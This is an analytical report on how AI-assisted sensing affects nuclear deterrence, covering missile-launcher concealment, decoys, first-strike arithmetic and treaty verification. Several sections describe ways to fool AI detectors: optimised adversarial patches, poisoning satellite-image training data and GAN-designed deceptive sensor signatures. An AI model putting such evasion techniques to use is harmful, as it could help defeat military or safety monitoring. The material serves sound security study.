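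A copy of the model lets an attacker rehearse, but it may not be essential. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the research institute RAND by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes attacks on a simple model that labelled 73 per cent of small everyday photographs correctly. An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8 per cent, and one who knew neither its design nor its training images still cut it to 18 per cent. The test was digital, and a military model might behave differently.

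Jingjie He adds that adversarial camouflage could in theory create decoys that overwhelm a system with false alarms, especially one that tracks moving objects. The article proposes a five-part defence: control access to data and models, build robust models, monitor them in use, share warnings across sectors and plan to adapt when a defence fails. It describes the threats but does not measure how likely they are. William & Mary geoLab's *Satellite Data Poisoning Project* notes that relatively little is known about how vulnerable satellite-image models are.

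An opponent's models learn from what its satellites photograph, so a state may be able to corrupt their training data without breaking into a computer. Shaya's radar networks learned to recognise vehicles partly by their surroundings. A missile force could encourage this reliance on surroundings by always parking beside the same kind of garage in peacetime, then disperse to different kinds of places in a crisis. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, suggest adding fake features to genuine radio traffic, so that an opponent has fewer clean examples to learn from. Controls on access to the data would not stop either method.

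Forged images are a greater threat to people who rely on commercial or public pictures than to a government that receives encrypted data from its own satellites. Forgery detectors that do well on familiar kinds of manipulation can do badly on new ones.

### Hiding vehicles from software

Software can create an adversarial pattern by starting with random colours and changing them step by step to lower a detector's confidence that a vehicle is present, while keeping the colours printable and the pattern smooth. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) used this method against a detector of cars in overhead photographs. They credit their table of results with real cars to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* by Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), so the two papers should count as one field test.

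For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues fixed printed patterns to a Jeep and drove it through the California desert while a drone filmed it, mostly from about 120 metres up. Zhang and colleagues describe the same flights and add a simulated radar test. In the table, plain numbers are mean average precision scores.

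| Test | Digital or real | Normal result | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours on car roofs (Woo and Lee) | Digital | 56 | 20 |
| Optimised pattern on car roofs (Woo and Lee) | Digital | 56 | 6 |
| Printed patterns on or around three cars (Du and colleagues) | Real, seen from 40 to 60 metres up | Full confidence score | 20–75% of that score |
| Large optimised pattern (Hartnett and colleagues) | Digital | 45 | 0 |
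| Printed patterns on a Jeep (Hartnett and colleagues) | Real, filmed by drone | Jeep usually located | No frame in which the patterns worked as intended |
| Metal reflector on vehicles (Zhang and colleagues) | Simulated radar | 57 | 32, or 56 after retraining |

Much of the digital effect came from covering the roof. Random colours lowered the score by 36 points, compared with 50 for the optimised pattern. Woo and Lee still attribute the loss mainly to the optimised patterns. Their measurements of the detector's confidence support this claim better, since the optimised pattern cut confidence by 73 per cent and random colours cut it by 29 per cent.

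A fall in confidence hides a car only if the score drops below the detector's reporting threshold. Suppose the detector normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5. The most effective printed pattern would cut the score to 0.18, so the detector would miss the car. The least effective would cut it only to about 0.67, so the detector would still report the car.

In Zhang and colleagues' slightly different account of the desert flights, the patterns made the detector split the Jeep into two objects at about 30 metres but stopped working above that height. The patterns probably failed because of their scale. One was designed using satellite images in which it would have covered a square 48 metres wide, but the print was 1.2 metres wide. Even on a computer, shrinking the pattern or the picture by about a tenth removed the effect. Woo and Lee varied the size of their patterns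 during design, but Hartnett's team did so for only one of theirs.

Hiding from satellites is harder still. At 30 centimetres per pixel, the roof pattern in the car trial would cover only about four pixels by three. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work from such distances, which is too large for a truck to carry. They also calculate that if a pattern fooled the software in 99 per cent of frames, the software would still detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video. That calculation assumes the frames are independent, but a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next.

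Deceiving radar requires a different tool, such as a corner reflector, a metal corner that sends radar waves back to their source. A reflector 30 centimetres wide can look as large to radar as 500 square metres, 50 times Li's figure for a missile truck. Retraining restored the detector's performance, and the reflector's bright spot may attract attention anyway. But Zhang and colleagues expect a countermeasure to take days to weeks to develop after somebody notices the attack, which may be too slow in a nuclear crisis.

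Simple methods can also be more effective than attacks designed with AI. In the same RAND study, software identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82 per cent of the time. An AI-designed attack reduced that to 70 per cent, while lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent. Even a 10 per cent cut in the sampling rate, which the human ear could not notice, seriously reduced accuracy.

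### Deception in the war in Ukraine

Ukrainian officials said in 2022 that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Ukraine had an interest in advertising this success, and the figure leaves out the decoys that Russian forces recognised and ignored.

Russia has used simple disguises on aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. Satellite photographs from 2023 show car tyres laid across the wings of its bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that the tyres made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. Her claim is somewhat credible because she was admitting a weakness, but she gave no error rates. A person would still recognise a bomber, and engineers could retrain a model on pictures of aircraft with tyres.

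Interference affects sensors more directly. Jingjie He cites a report of strange electromagnetic interference over Crimea in November 2023. Strong interference can hide the ground from a radar satellite, but it also reveals that somebody is transmitting there.

Deception can also use sound and movement. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes a Ukrainian attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices. Dozens of robotic ground vehicles, supported by drones, then attacked elsewhere and took a section of trench.

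Ryan and Singer add that deception is central to Russian and Chinese doctrine, and that Chinese commanders must create their own deception plans rather than leave them to staff officers. Doctrine is better evidence of intent than of skill, however. The decoys in the Ukrainian examples also had to work for a short time, while a missile force has to deceive satellites that may watch it for years. It could store its best decoys until a crisis, but it would then have had little chance to test them.

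### Geist's argument that AI favours the hider

RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that more data will not make hidden nuclear forces easy to find. One reason, according to *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, is that some of the data will be wrong, sometimes deliberately. An analyst needs a theory of which reports to discount, and that theory has to come from outside the data. If the theory is wrong, more reports may only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

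The second reason is computational. Many different arrangements of forces can fit the same set of detections. More sensors rule out some of those arrangements, but the software has to check every new report against all the others, and Geist argues that this work grows faster than computing power can. Lin notes that this result applies to the worst case. Ordinary cases may be manageable, and software can often find a nearly correct answer with much less work if its assumptions about the problem are sound. A clever hider would try to make those assumptions false, so the computational argument is most convincing when the hider also uses deception.

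AI could help the hider deceive AI-assisted sensing. Geist and Blumenthal describe generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces fakes, another tries to detect them, and both improve through the competition. Such a system could design fake sensor signatures of missile launchers and arrange decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment so that an opponent can't make sense of the whole. They call this a "fog of war machine". The hider can build it from complete data on its own forces, while the hunter has only partial and possibly false data about them.

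The hider's advantage is limited, however, because the hider knows its own trucks but not the hunter's sensors and software. A decoy that fools Chinese satellites might not fool better American ones. Geist and Blumenthal themselves quote Bracken's remark that it is hard to prove a deception will work. The argument for the hider's advantage is therefore stronger for China and Russia, which can rehearse against their own satellites, than for North Korea, which has few sensors.

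Lin supports Geist's argument with historical examples. States countered missile defences with multiple warheads, and countered radar with jamming and low flying. But countermeasures can take a long time to succeed. During the Cold War, American submarines often followed Soviet ones from port, long after the Soviet navy first had reason to prevent it.

### Can a decoy fool several sensors?

A trick designed for one sensor usually fails against another. Zhang and colleagues point out that a printed pattern would not fool a radar or a radio receiver, so they recommend combining sensors. In the earlier example, a map cell that triggered the radar, optical and signals cues had a 90 per cent chance of holding a launcher. Suppose the hider adds 200 flat pictures of launchers that fool only the optical detector. Almost none would trigger all three cues, so the chance would stay at 90 per cent.

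Now suppose the 200 decoys are shaped like launchers, reflect radar like them and transmit like them, so that they trigger the three cues as often as real launchers do. About 86 decoys would then pass all three tests, along with 43 launchers and 5 empty cells, and the chance that any given detection was a real launcher would fall to 32 per cent. A fourth sensor would help only if it measured something the decoy builders had not copied. This is the same independence problem in fusion, but here an opponent deliberately creates the shared error.

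Several sensors can fail together even when nobody is trying to fool them. Zhang and colleagues examine a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle. The car had cameras, radar and laser sensors. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, its software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time, so it could not predict her path.

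Their remedy is to keep a record of each object's movements regardless of its current label. Tracking a truck from the garrison gate would help against decoys in the same way. The hider could respond by sending trucks and decoys into the same tunnel and bringing them out through several exits.

### The cost of decoys, launchers and satellites

Inflatable copies of tanks and rocket launchers cost roughly $10,000 to $100,000 each, according to Inflatech, a Czech company that makes them. A real HIMARS launcher costs about $5 million. Reliable prices for the trucks that launch Chinese and Russian intercontinental missiles are hard to find, but they are much larger than a HIMARS. An ICEYE radar satellite costs $5–10 million to build, which would buy between 50 and 1,000 inflatables.

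This comparison overstates the decoy's advantage. A fake that also drives, gives off heat and transmits would cost much more than an inflatable, and it would need a crew and somewhere to hide. One satellite can also watch every opponent on its path. But decoys use up an attacker's warheads as well as its sensors' time. At Li's figure of two warheads per slow-moving launcher, 100 launchers would take 200 warheads, and 200 convincing decoys would take another 400. The United States has about 1,770 warheads deployed.

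### When deception makes war more likely

Ryan and Singer distinguish deception that increases ambiguity from deception that makes one wrong answer more attractive. The difference could be critical for nuclear forces. An opponent that knows it cannot tell real launchers from fakes has good reason not to attack, but one that wrongly believes it has found every launcher might think a first strike was safe. If it attacked, the hidden missiles would survive to retaliate, but deterrence would already have failed.

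According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist thinks AI-assisted deception could allow nuclear deterrence to hold. But in their earlier article, Geist and Blumenthal expected "a more jittery world", in which each side would suspect that even honest efforts at openness were staged.

Decoy movements can also look like preparations for war. A state that sends out 200 fake convoys in a crisis to protect its real ones may persuade the other side's analysts that it is about to attack.

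The gravest danger is false or missing information in a warning system. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), an article on RAND workshops, describes the fear that commanders could launch strikes on advice from AI assistants fed wrong information. *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability* warns that failures caused by data poisoning could spill over into conflicts and escalate them. Neither gives an actual case, but in 1979 exercise data on American warning screens looked like a real attack, though no one had intended to deceive.

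A wooden decoy launcher in a forest carries little risk of making an opponent think an attack has begun, because warning satellites detect rocket exhaust. Jamming and poisoned data carry much more risk, because the state using them cannot be sure which of its opponent's systems they will reach. If they blinded a warning satellite or corrupted its software, the opponent might conclude that it was under attack.

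## Could better sensing make a first strike more likely?

Better sensing could make a first strike more likely even if it never finds every weapon, because a country can fear its rival's sensors even when they are too weak to make the rival confident of success. Direct evidence is lacking. Armed forces have only begun to use newer AI in nuclear work, so Michael Horowitz (2026) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that it is too early to measure the effect. The arguments therefore depend on their premises, some of which can be tested with simple arithmetic.

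### The temptation to disarm an opponent

A state might attack first if it expected to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent could launch them. Strategists call this a splendid first strike. The attacker would have to locate every weapon at about the same moment, trust those locations enough to risk its own cities on them, and expect to be better off afterwards.

An illustrative model shows how hard this is. Suppose an opponent has N launchers and the attack destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. Then

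chance that none survives = p^N

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 12 | 90% | 1.2 | 28% |
| 12 | 99% | 0.12 | 89% |

The probability p also depends on whether the launcher is still there when the warhead arrives and whether the warhead works. If one warhead in ten fails, an attacker with perfect sensors has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a given launcher with one warhead, 99 per cent with two and 99.9 per cent with three. A 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers would therefore take three warheads per launcher, or 300 in total.

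Small arsenals are much more exposed. An attack that would almost certainly fail against 100 launchers has a 28 per cent chance of success against 12, and a small country is also easier to watch. But the attack would still probably fail, and the defender could cut the attacker's chance to 8 per cent fairly cheaply by doubling its force to 24 launchers.

The best objection to the temptation argument is that nobody can test a first strike in advance. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, make this point in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in March 2026. Although a navy can practise following one submarine, no state can rehearse destroying every submarine, truck and silo at once. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the location of all of China's nuclear weapons with "100% certainty".

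### When launchers survive or die together

The model assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which is rarely true. A stolen dispersal plan, for example, could expose all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker has the plan, and that the attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher with the plan and an 81 per cent chance without it. The average is still 90 per cent, but the chance of destroying all 100 launchers rises from 0.003 per cent to 18 per cent. Extra launchers of the same kind add little protection against such a failure. A state is safer if it hides its weapons in different ways, such as on trucks and in submarines.

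Shared errors can also ruin the attack. A new type of camouflage or a flaw in the detection software could hide dozens of launchers at once, and a stolen plan could be a deliberate fake. If there is a 10 per cent chance of such an error, the attacker's chance of success cannot exceed 90 per cent, however many warheads it fires. According to CNAS, how dangerous an AI system is in nuclear affairs depends on how far it becomes a single point of failure, what role humans play, and whether AI favours offence or defence.

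### How much does one survivor matter?

A single surviving submarine may be enough to deter an attack. Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and that even the 40 or so on a British boat could destroy many cities. He says most academic specialists therefore think it matters little whether an attacker can destroy 90 per cent of a large arsenal, because the remaining 10 per cent would still be devastating.

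A rival school of thought, damage limitation, has long shaped American nuclear policy. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20, so they value sensors that can find most of an opponent's weapons, even if they miss some.

Missile defence strengthens their case. Suppose each of the 100 launchers carries a missile with one warhead, the attack destroys each launcher with 90 per cent probability, and interceptors stop each surviving missile with 80 per cent probability. Each launcher then has a 2 per cent chance of landing a warhead, and the chance that no warhead lands is 13 per cent, compared with 0.003 per cent without the defence. Real interceptors would face cheap decoys and missiles from unexpected directions. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range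 missiles but not Russia's.

Limiting the damage from retaliation also changes a leader's reasoning in a crisis. Suppose, again for illustration, that a leader counts only damage to their own country. Being struck first would cause 100 units of damage, and striking first would bring retaliation causing 90. Waiting causes no damage unless an attack comes, so striking first reduces the expected damage only if the chance of an attack is above 90 per cent. If better sensors cut the expected damage from retaliation to 20 units, that threshold falls to 20 per cent.

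Real leaders consider more than this calculation. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and never used them to stop it from building its own. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to public opinion and to American leaders' wish not to start another war. But an opponent can make the same calculation and cannot be sure that such restraint will last.

### The fear of being disarmed

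It takes less to make a government fear a disarming strike than to tempt its opponent to launch one. The government only has to believe that the opponent might find its weapons and might attack them. It could then send its launchers out of their garrisons early in a crisis, adopt launch on warning, let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital, or plan to use nuclear weapons sooner.

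CSIS's *Advanced Situational Awareness and Implications for Integrated Deterrence* uses North Korea as an example. If the country's leaders suspected that the United States could track and destroy their mobile missiles, they might treat any American surveillance aircraft in their airspace as a threat to those missiles, even if its crew was looking for something else. They would then have a reason to prepare their forces for early use.

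Each protective step has a drawback. Winter-Levy notes that launchers driven faster to avoid tracking are more likely to have accidents. Units that stay off the radio are harder to find but also harder to control. A state that launches on warning risks responding to a false alarm. The Jamestown Foundation reported in 2025 that as China moves towards this posture, it also has more reason to use AI to process warning data.

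Early use is the least convincing of these responses for a weak state. North Korea could not disarm the United States by firing first, so it would bring on the destruction it feared. Its leaders might still fire a few weapons in the hope of shocking an opponent into stopping. Dispersal and launch on warning seem more likely because they postpone the decision to fire.

Horowitz offers the main objection to this argument. Armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to control escalation, so both have strong reasons not to hand decisions to unreliable software or junior officers. He expects the danger to depend on how secure a state feels. A government confident that it could retaliate can be cautious, while North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted to automate. This is only a prediction, but it suggests that the risk is greatest where forces are small and surveillance is most effective.

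### Arms racing

A state can also respond to better sensors by building more launchers. In the model above, if an attack destroys each launcher with 90 per cent probability, the defender needs 44 launchers to keep the chance of losing them all below 1 per cent. If better sensing raises that probability to 99 per cent, the defender needs 459. The attacker may then want more warheads to cover the new launchers, and the defender may read those warheads as preparation for a first strike.

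This argument assumes that building launchers is the defender's best response. Decoys, netting and tunnels may be cheaper, and they lower p instead of raising N. In some cases, building launchers could also make a crisis safer, because a state with many survivable weapons has less reason to fire in a hurry. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a secure second strike may survive only through this cycle of measures and countermeasures, and they consider the expense and mutual hostility serious drawbacks.

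The CSIS study of situational awareness predicts that China will respond mainly with larger forces, Russia with weapons that evade surveillance, and both with ways to attack or blind satellites. In a crisis, attacks on satellites are the most worrying of these responses because satellites used for surveillance may also carry sensors that warn of missile launches.

### Less time to decide

AI could leave leaders less time to decide even if it is never used in a nuclear system. Horowitz describes how leaders might fear that an AI-assisted conventional attack would defeat them, or destroy their command posts, before they had time to consider using nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority in peacetime. People under time pressure also rely more on quick, intuitive judgements, which makes them more likely to accept what a machine recommends.

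Horowitz also raises objections to this argument. Nuclear planners already prepare for conventional defeat and short decision times, and a state that loses quickly can still retaliate if its submarines remain hidden. The argument is stronger when one command system serves both conventional and nuclear forces, because a conventional attack on it could cut leaders off from their nuclear weapons.

### Conventional strikes that hit nuclear forces

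Entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, could turn a conventional air campaign into a nuclear crisis. This could happen if the two kinds of force share launchers, bases, satellites or command posts; the attacker cannot or does not separate them; and the victim treats the loss as an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an American campaign against its launchers could destroy nuclear weapons unintentionally. If one launcher in ten has a nuclear warhead and the campaign destroys ten launchers at random, there is a 65 per cent chance that it destroys at least one nuclear weapon. AI-assisted targeting could raise the risk by finding more launchers each day, unless the software or its users can identify the nuclear ones. A surveillance drone could cause alarm without firing if it followed a nuclear unit that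 the drone's operators mistook for a conventional one.

The United States faces the same problem with its infrared satellites, which warn of nuclear attack and also help conventional missile defences. CSIS reports that some Chinese experts have argued for acting against American early-warning satellites in a conventional war, so that Chinese missiles could reach regional targets. American officers could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack.

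The best real test so far is Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, known as Spider's Web. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reports that Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and launched them from trucks near the bases. Some used AI trained to recognise Russian aircraft. Ukrainian sources claimed that the attack hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13. In early commercial images and videos, at least 11 bombers and two airborne radar aircraft appeared damaged or destroyed. Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* adds that, by Ukraine's account, some of the damaged aircraft were used for nuclear command and control.

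Ukraine chose these targets because Russia was using the bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. Russia's published doctrine lists attacks on military infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response among its conditions for nuclear use, and CSIS judged that this attack met that condition. Yet CSIS found no public sign in the following days that Russia had changed its nuclear posture. This is good evidence that damage to nuclear forces does not automatically lead to nuclear war.

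Russia's muted response to Spider's Web, Ukraine's drone attack on its bombers, is weaker evidence of how it would respond to attacks on other weapons. Bombers carry only 586 of Russia's estimated 2,832 strategic warheads, so their loss hardly threatened its ability to retaliate. Russia had objected more strongly in May 2024, when Ukraine struck its early-warning radars, and had blamed Western support. Open Nuclear Network's *Beyond Borders, Below Thresholds* warns that the muted response to Spider's Web could encourage Ukraine to attack missile bases or submarine facilities, and that Russia might not show the same restraint then. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could not have mistaken the drones for the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike, as it might have if they had been American.

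### Could a large AI lead undo deterrence?

Most of these arguments assume that AI improves existing sensors gradually. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the more radical argument that by the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the intellectual work of designing and producing weapons and cut their cost by a factor of ten. A state far ahead in AI could then afford large fleets of radar and lidar satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads might reduce an attack's expected death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which could weaken the moral barrier to launching one.

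The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of one more weapon with the price of defeating it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, which favours the attacker. An interceptor price of $100,000 would favour the defender, but that would require a hundredfold fall. The tenfold saving that Pimpale forecasts would only make the two prices equal.

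Pimpale supports the forecast with the financial accounts of two space-launch companies. Research, development and administration, the work AI could most easily take over, make up roughly half to two-thirds of their spending. Eliminating those costs would make the products two to three times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would require AI to remove most of the production cost as well. Pimpale gives some reason to think it could. A satellite's star tracker can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the cost of design and testing is spread over a small production run. The argument also assumes that the lagging state's costs stay the same, but a rival only a few years behind would be building cheaper missiles and decoys too.

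The weakest part is the plan for finding submarines, which relies on lidar and on using radar to detect their wakes. Calculations by Sanchez and Stefanick suggest that neither method could track slow, deep submarines across an ocean. Lower costs would make it possible to buy more satellites, but the wakes would still be just as small.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think retaliation will probably stay secure. An attacker could try to destroy the weapons, block the order to fire them or intercept the missiles, and they find serious obstacles to each. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation, since British submarines carry a sealed letter with the prime minister's instructions for what to do if the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose, though accounts differ on how automatic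 it was. Cyberattacks are the hardest threat to assess, because outsiders do not know what weaknesses command networks have and an attacker could not safely test its malware on them beforehand.

The disagreement is largely about speed. Winter-Levy says what matters is whether one state turns AI progress into military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Thousands of new satellites or interceptors would be visible for years, giving rivals time to respond. Software that found launchers in data a state already collected could remain secret and might open a temporary window of vulnerability. Such a window may have opened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the Soviet navy was slow to adapt and the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better than is commonly acknowledged, though never well enough for a disarming strike. A secret advantage has limited political use, because threatening an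 opponent with it would reveal it and prompt countermeasures. It would be useful mainly for a surprise attack, and leaders would have to trust a system that had never been tested in a real one.

Pimpale and the two sceptics agree that the transition could be dangerous even if no state ever gains a disarming capability. Pimpale expects a lagging state to consider building more weapons, negotiating limits or sabotaging the leader's AI programme. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises a related forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers would use cyberattacks, or even bombs, against a rival's AI data centres to stop it developing superintelligence alone. Such attacks could start a war over a capability that no state yet had.

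### The Tsinghua report and China's build-up

In a 2018 report for Tsinghua University, *Uncertainties: Why Are We Concerned about the Impact of AI on International Security?*, the Chinese scholars Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that AI does not have to destroy the basis of deterrence between major powers to be destabilising. As Saalman summarises the report, it is enough for AI to weaken the credibility of nuclear retaliation. Chen and Zhu wrote that American work on tracking mobile launchers had increased Chinese and Russian concern, and that leaders could face a choice between attacking too early and losing the war. They suggested remedies including stronger silos, deception and attacks on the enemy's sensors, but warned that such steps could cause further misjudgement.

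The model shows how much a mistaken belief could matter. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, but the defender believes the figure is 99 per cent. The true chance of losing the whole force is 0.003 per cent, yet the defender acts as if it were 37 per cent. If the attacker believes the figure is 99.9 per cent, it may strike expecting no launchers to survive, and then face about ten that did.

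Such mistakes are most likely early in a technology's life, when, as Horowitz argues, people tend to overestimate how well it works. They are also hard to correct. A government cannot prove that its sensors are too weak to find an opponent's missiles without revealing how the sensors work, which would help the opponent hide the missiles. Even then, the opponent would probably suspect that the government was keeping its best sensors secret.

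Not all Chinese experts share this fear. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) argue that American military AI could encourage pre-emptive nuclear strikes and an arms race. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), however, conclude that AI strengthens the conventional deterrence of major powers without affecting stability based on nuclear weapons. Chinese authors may also have taken some of the concern from the Western studies they cite.

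AI may have contributed to China's decision to build its three new silo fields, but the evidence does not show that the fields were a response to AI. The Tsinghua report appeared before China built them, but it is an academic report, so it shows that experts had fears about AI, not that those fears influenced the leadership. CSIS infers from China's expansion that its leaders feel vulnerable to American surveillance, missile defences and conventional precision weapons, and AI is at most one part of the surveillance threat. China may also want to deter American intervention in a war over Taiwan, replace ageing missiles or gain equal status with the United States and Russia.

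The choice of silos fits several of these explanations. Satellites can see silos easily, so they don't restore concealment. They would suit planners who expected hiding to become harder and instead wanted a faster launch and more targets for an attacker to hit, but they would equally suit planners who just wanted a larger force quickly.

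## Could better sensing calm crises and support arms control?

Better sensing can calm a crisis if it shows that an opponent is not preparing to attack. It can also support arms control, and satellites have helped verify nuclear treaties since the 1970s. Both benefits depend on what is visible from above. Analysts can count silos and bombers accurately in satellite images, but they cannot use those images to distinguish a real warhead from a fake or to learn how software has shaped a general's briefing.

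### Reassurance in a crisis

Governments that know little about an opponent's weapons tend to plan for the worst. Slides from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describe the 1940s and 1950s as a time when nobody could verify anything, so the worst case was the only safe assumption. Satellite images can replace some of that guesswork. If they show an opponent's bombers unarmed and its missile trucks in their garrisons, leaders have less reason to fire first out of fear.

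When sensors detect no preparations for an attack, leaders should be more reassured if the sensors were likely to catch them. Suppose, for illustration, that leaders see a 10 per cent chance that an opponent is preparing to attack. If their sensors would detect real preparations 80 per cent of the time and never give a false alarm, detecting nothing lowers that chance to about 2 per cent. If the sensors would detect preparations only 20 per cent of the time, detecting nothing lowers it to 8 per cent. AI could improve detection by checking every known base every day. But if sensors with the 80 per cent detection rate also gave a false alarm on one in ten days when the opponent was not preparing to attack, a report of preparations would raise the chance from 10 to 47 per cent.

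Images that show no unusual activity are least informative about weapons that are ready to fire. A missile on high alert in a silo needs no crane or convoy before launch, and a submarine at sea is out of sight. Such images are more informative about a state that keeps its warheads apart from its missiles, as Pakistan does and China mostly does, because it would have to bring them together before a launch.

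Governments can also use public satellite images to check each other's threats. *Using emerging technology for escalation management*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, argues that optical and radar satellites can verify Russia's nuclear threats since its 2022 invasion of Ukraine and put them in context. If a threat comes without movement at storage sites, other governments can respond more calmly. But a state that knows this might move a few convoys to make its next threat more believable.

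Exposing military preparations could also deter surprise attacks. An attacker who needs to catch missile trucks in their garrisons loses that chance if the defender sees the attack coming and disperses the trucks. But exposure may not stop a determined government. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though radar satellites had recorded the tracks of military vehicles near a Russian base at Yelnya.

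Sensing also has to reassure both sides. If only one side has good sensors, it gains confidence while the other feels watched. Commercial satellites narrow that gap, since any government can buy their images. AI can also reassure a state by protecting its forces. A 2023 study by McDonnell and colleagues for CNA, an American research organisation, lists survivability and resilience among the areas where AI could reduce nuclear risk.

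### Why an image that counts missiles can help target them

Verifying arms control requires knowing how many launchers a state has, while attacking them requires knowing where they will be when the warheads arrive. A day-old image can confirm that a brigade still has 12 launcher trucks, but it is little help in hitting one that has since left, which at 50 km/h could be anywhere within an area of about 4.5 million square kilometres. Verification can therefore rely on occasional images of known bases, without the constant tracking that threatens mobile missiles.

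The two uses still overlap. An image used to count trucks in a garrison also gives an attacker the coordinates of the garages, which are useful if the attack comes before the trucks leave. If a state displays its trucks for counting, its opponent would also get confirmed pictures of them for training detection software.

The sensitive information about silos is which ones hold missiles. If China has filled only 100 or so of its 320 new silos, an attacker who knew which ones could aim about 100 warheads instead of at least 320. A state that relies on this uncertainty has good reason to refuse to open its silos for a satellite. Checking only a few silos a year would reveal less, particularly if the state could move missiles between silos afterwards.

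### How satellites supported past treaties

Arms-control negotiators call a state's own satellites, radars and signals interception its national technical means. The United States and Russia gathered most of their treaty-monitoring information with these systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. From the 1980s, their treaties added data exchanges and on-site inspections to confirm that information.

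SALT II, a 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that limited missile launchers and bombers, is the main precedent for verifying arms control without inspectors. The US Senate never ratified it, but both countries observed it until 1986 (Morić and Korda 2025, *Inspections without Inspectors*). Each monitored the other with satellites and other intelligence, and agreed not to interfere with the other's monitoring or impede it through concealment.

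New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads, and it allowed 18 inspections a year. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms-control specialists, found that combining inspections with national technical means gave both countries high confidence in their counts. During a visit, inspectors chose a missile and the host exposed its front end. The inspectors counted the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, by the bumps they made under a cover. Inspections could miss mobile launchers, because Russia had an hour to lock down a base after learning of an inspection, which was often long enough to drive them away.

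Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. Nearly two years later, the US State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in "any large-scale activity above the Treaty limits". Morić and Korda conclude that remote monitoring can detect significant violations without inspections. But American analysts could compare what they saw with information from years of earlier declarations and inspections, which becomes outdated. The US government was less sure about warheads. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the government's 2024 compliance report stated that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of that year.

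In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement. Both countries can now put hundreds more warheads on missiles they already have. Satellites are worst at detecting this kind of change, because the number of launchers stays the same.

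### The Chinese silo fields

Open-source researchers found about 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. Korda (2026) writes in *Eyes in the Sky* that until then China had been thought to have a small arsenal of a couple of hundred weapons. Korda's team and others had long followed clues in Chinese state media, and in 2019 the team reported a new silo at a training area near Jilantai.

The fields became public over about six weeks in 2021. On 30 June, The Washington Post reported that analysts had found more than 100 silos under construction in China's western desert. The Federation of American Scientists announced a second field on 26 July, and the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute described a probable third on 12 August.

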